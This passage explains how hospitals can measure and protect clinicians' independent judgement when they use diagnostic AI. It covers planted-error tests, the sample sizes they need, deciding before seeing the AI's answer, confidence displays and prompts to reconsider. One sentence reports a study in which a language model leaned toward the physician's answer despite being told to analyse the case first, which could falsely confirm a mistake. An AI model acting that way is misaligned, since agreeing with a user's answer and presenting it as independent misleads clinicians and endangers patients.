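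Time per case is easy to collect but harder to interpret. A few seconds per scan is good evidence that nobody could have examined it properly, but a long reading may only mean that the AI marked many spots to check. In the eye-tracking experiment that AuntMinnie reported, readers spent 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more AI marks and 25 seconds on those with none. Some lapses are too small to show up in time per case. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a summary of that research, reports that readers' gaze rested on a point for an average of 0.54 seconds when the AI had raised a false alarm and 0.56 seconds when they worked without AI.

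#### Unaided skill and patients' objections

To test how well clinicians perform without AI, a hospital can give them a set of old cases, perhaps every six months. Using old cases means that no current patient loses the benefit of the tool. The set should include cases the AI gets wrong, because clinicians contribute most by catching those. It should also change each time, or clinicians may remember the answers. Old images cannot test scanning skill, so where clinicians make the images themselves, the hospital has to test them while they scan. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator.

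A count of how often objections change decisions is hard to interpret because nobody knows what the right number would be. A hospital could instead send two actors with the same scan and medical history to the same doctor some weeks apart, one wanting every possible test and the other wanting to avoid invasive ones. If the doctor books the same biopsy for both, their wishes probably did not influence the decision.

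### Planting wrong outputs

In a planted-error test, the hospital gives clinicians cases with known diagnoses and replaces some of the AI's outputs with wrong ones. Old or invented cases are safest, because in live use a planted error could harm a patient if nobody removed it in time. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists on invented breast cases and recommends this approach for testing a tool before real use. A test should record the treatment decision as well as the diagnosis, because a clinician could diagnose a case correctly and still follow the AI's wrong advice about what to do next.

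The planted errors should include both false alarms and missed disease. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the readers in the eye-tracking experiment coped well with false alarms but were much worse at detecting cancers when the AI had missed them. A hospital that planted only false alarms would have concluded that these readers were in control.

#### What 9 out of 20 shows

Suppose a department plants 20 errors and its clinicians catch 9 of them, or 45%. Because the sample is so small, that result is reasonably compatible with true catch rates from about 26% to 66% (the 95% interval).

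The department can conclude that its clinicians miss a substantial share of errors like these, since even a 66% catch rate would leave a third uncaught. It can also reject a claim that they catch four in five. But it cannot tell whether they catch more or less than half, or whether they do worse than a department that caught 12 of 20. The result also doesn't show that the AI caused the misses. To test that, the department would need to have the clinicians read the same cases without AI as well.

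The interval is also too wide to show whether the clinicians improve on the AI. Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time and clinicians wrongly override 3% of its correct outputs. By the joint-error formula, the combined error rate is 6.6% if clinicians catch 26% of the AI's errors, which is worse than the AI alone, and 4.6% if they catch 66%, which is better. The department also has to measure the rate of wrong overrides. If the test included 180 correct outputs and clinicians wrongly overrode five of them, the true rate could be between about 1% and 6%.

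The number of planted errors needed for a given margin is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the expected catch rate and *m* is the margin either side. With *p* at 45%, a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 95 planted errors, and a margin of 5 points requires about 380. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 45% to 60% after training, the department would need about 170 in each round.

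These figures are valid only if every reading gives independent information, but one person's readings tend to be correlated. If ten radiologists each read ten planted errors, and the correlation between one person's readings is 0.1, the 100 readings give only as much information as about 53 independent ones. If only one output in ten is wrong, to keep clinicians from becoming too suspicious, a test with 95 errors also requires 950 cases, or about 48 hours of reading at three minutes each. Small hospitals would have to pool their results. Even then, clinicians who know they are being tested may look more carefully than usual.

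### Working methods that might preserve judgement

A hospital that finds too many missed errors can change how clinicians use the AI.

#### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Having doctors decide before they consult the AI, as Rosenbacke and colleagues advise, also gives a hospital the record it needs to tell correct overrides from incorrect ones. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this method with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight recorded their own answers first.

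Those who decided first agreed with the AI less often, on 89% of findings against 91%. On findings where experts rarely disagree, this group was right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). By these figures, deciding first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, counting all errors equally. The differences are small and may be partly due to chance.

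Radiologists took about 190 seconds per image whether or not they decided first. But those who decided first rarely reconsidered. They changed only 70 of 10,560 findings, which was about 5% of the findings on which they had disagreed with the AI. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. The method may therefore preserve clinicians' mistakes as well as their good judgement.

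Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see a language model's opinion before or after giving their own on difficult written cases. Those who saw it first scored 85% and took 631 seconds per case. Those who decided first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion, and took 688 seconds per case. The differences between the groups in final score and time could both be due to chance. If the extra 57 seconds is real, a doctor with 20 such cases a day would spend 19 more minutes on them. The trial planted no errors, so it does not show whether deciding first protects doctors from bad advice.

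In one study, researchers instructed an AI model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but its analysis still seemed to lean towards that answer. A physician who had made a mistake could then receive false confirmation of it, because the model's support would appear independent. A hospital can avoid this by having the model produce its answer before anyone enters the physician's.

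Evidence that deciding first protects people from wrong advice is mixed. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found a clear benefit, but in trainee teachers. In the mammogram experiment that AuntMinnieEurope described, six radiologists followed wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before reading and 33.9% when they saw it afterwards. Adding heat maps made a much larger difference, cutting the rates to 17.8% and 17.2%, a better result than heat maps had in the biased-model experiment on pneumonia. But the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

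#### Showing confidence

Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 pharmacists to check whether photographs of filled medicine bottles matched the prescription. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw a chart of how certain it was. When the AI wrongly approved a bottle, pharmacists who saw the chart rejected it 25 of 30 times (83.3%), against 23 of 30 (76.7%) for the others. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, and a difference of two rejections is far too small to show that the chart helped.

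The chart also made pharmacists less likely to accept correct bottles that the AI had approved. They accepted 94.1% of these bottles with the chart and 99.2% without it, a difference that would mean about 500 more needless checks per 10,000 correct bottles. Pharmacists usually decided faster with the chart, which would offset some of the time spent on those checks. A needless check also does far less harm than giving a patient the wrong drug, so the extra checks might be worthwhile if a larger trial confirmed that the chart prevents such mistakes.

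#### Prompts to reconsider

Software can also make clinicians pause, for example by asking why the AI's answer might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes research in which this question reduced over-reliance, although people often disliked the methods that worked best. However, *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients. Three such interventions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, so prompts may be least useful to the clinicians who most need them.

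If a prompt appeared on every case, clinicians would soon click through it without thinking. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends a pause only when the AI's output conflicts with what clinicians find at the bedside. This saves time but misses cases where the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, so a hospital would still need second readings of a random sample of cases where they agree. Requiring clinicians to decide before seeing the AI's output in a random tenth of cases would maintain the record of first decisions and take about a tenth of the time needed to do this in every case, though clinicians might be more careful in those cases than in the rest.
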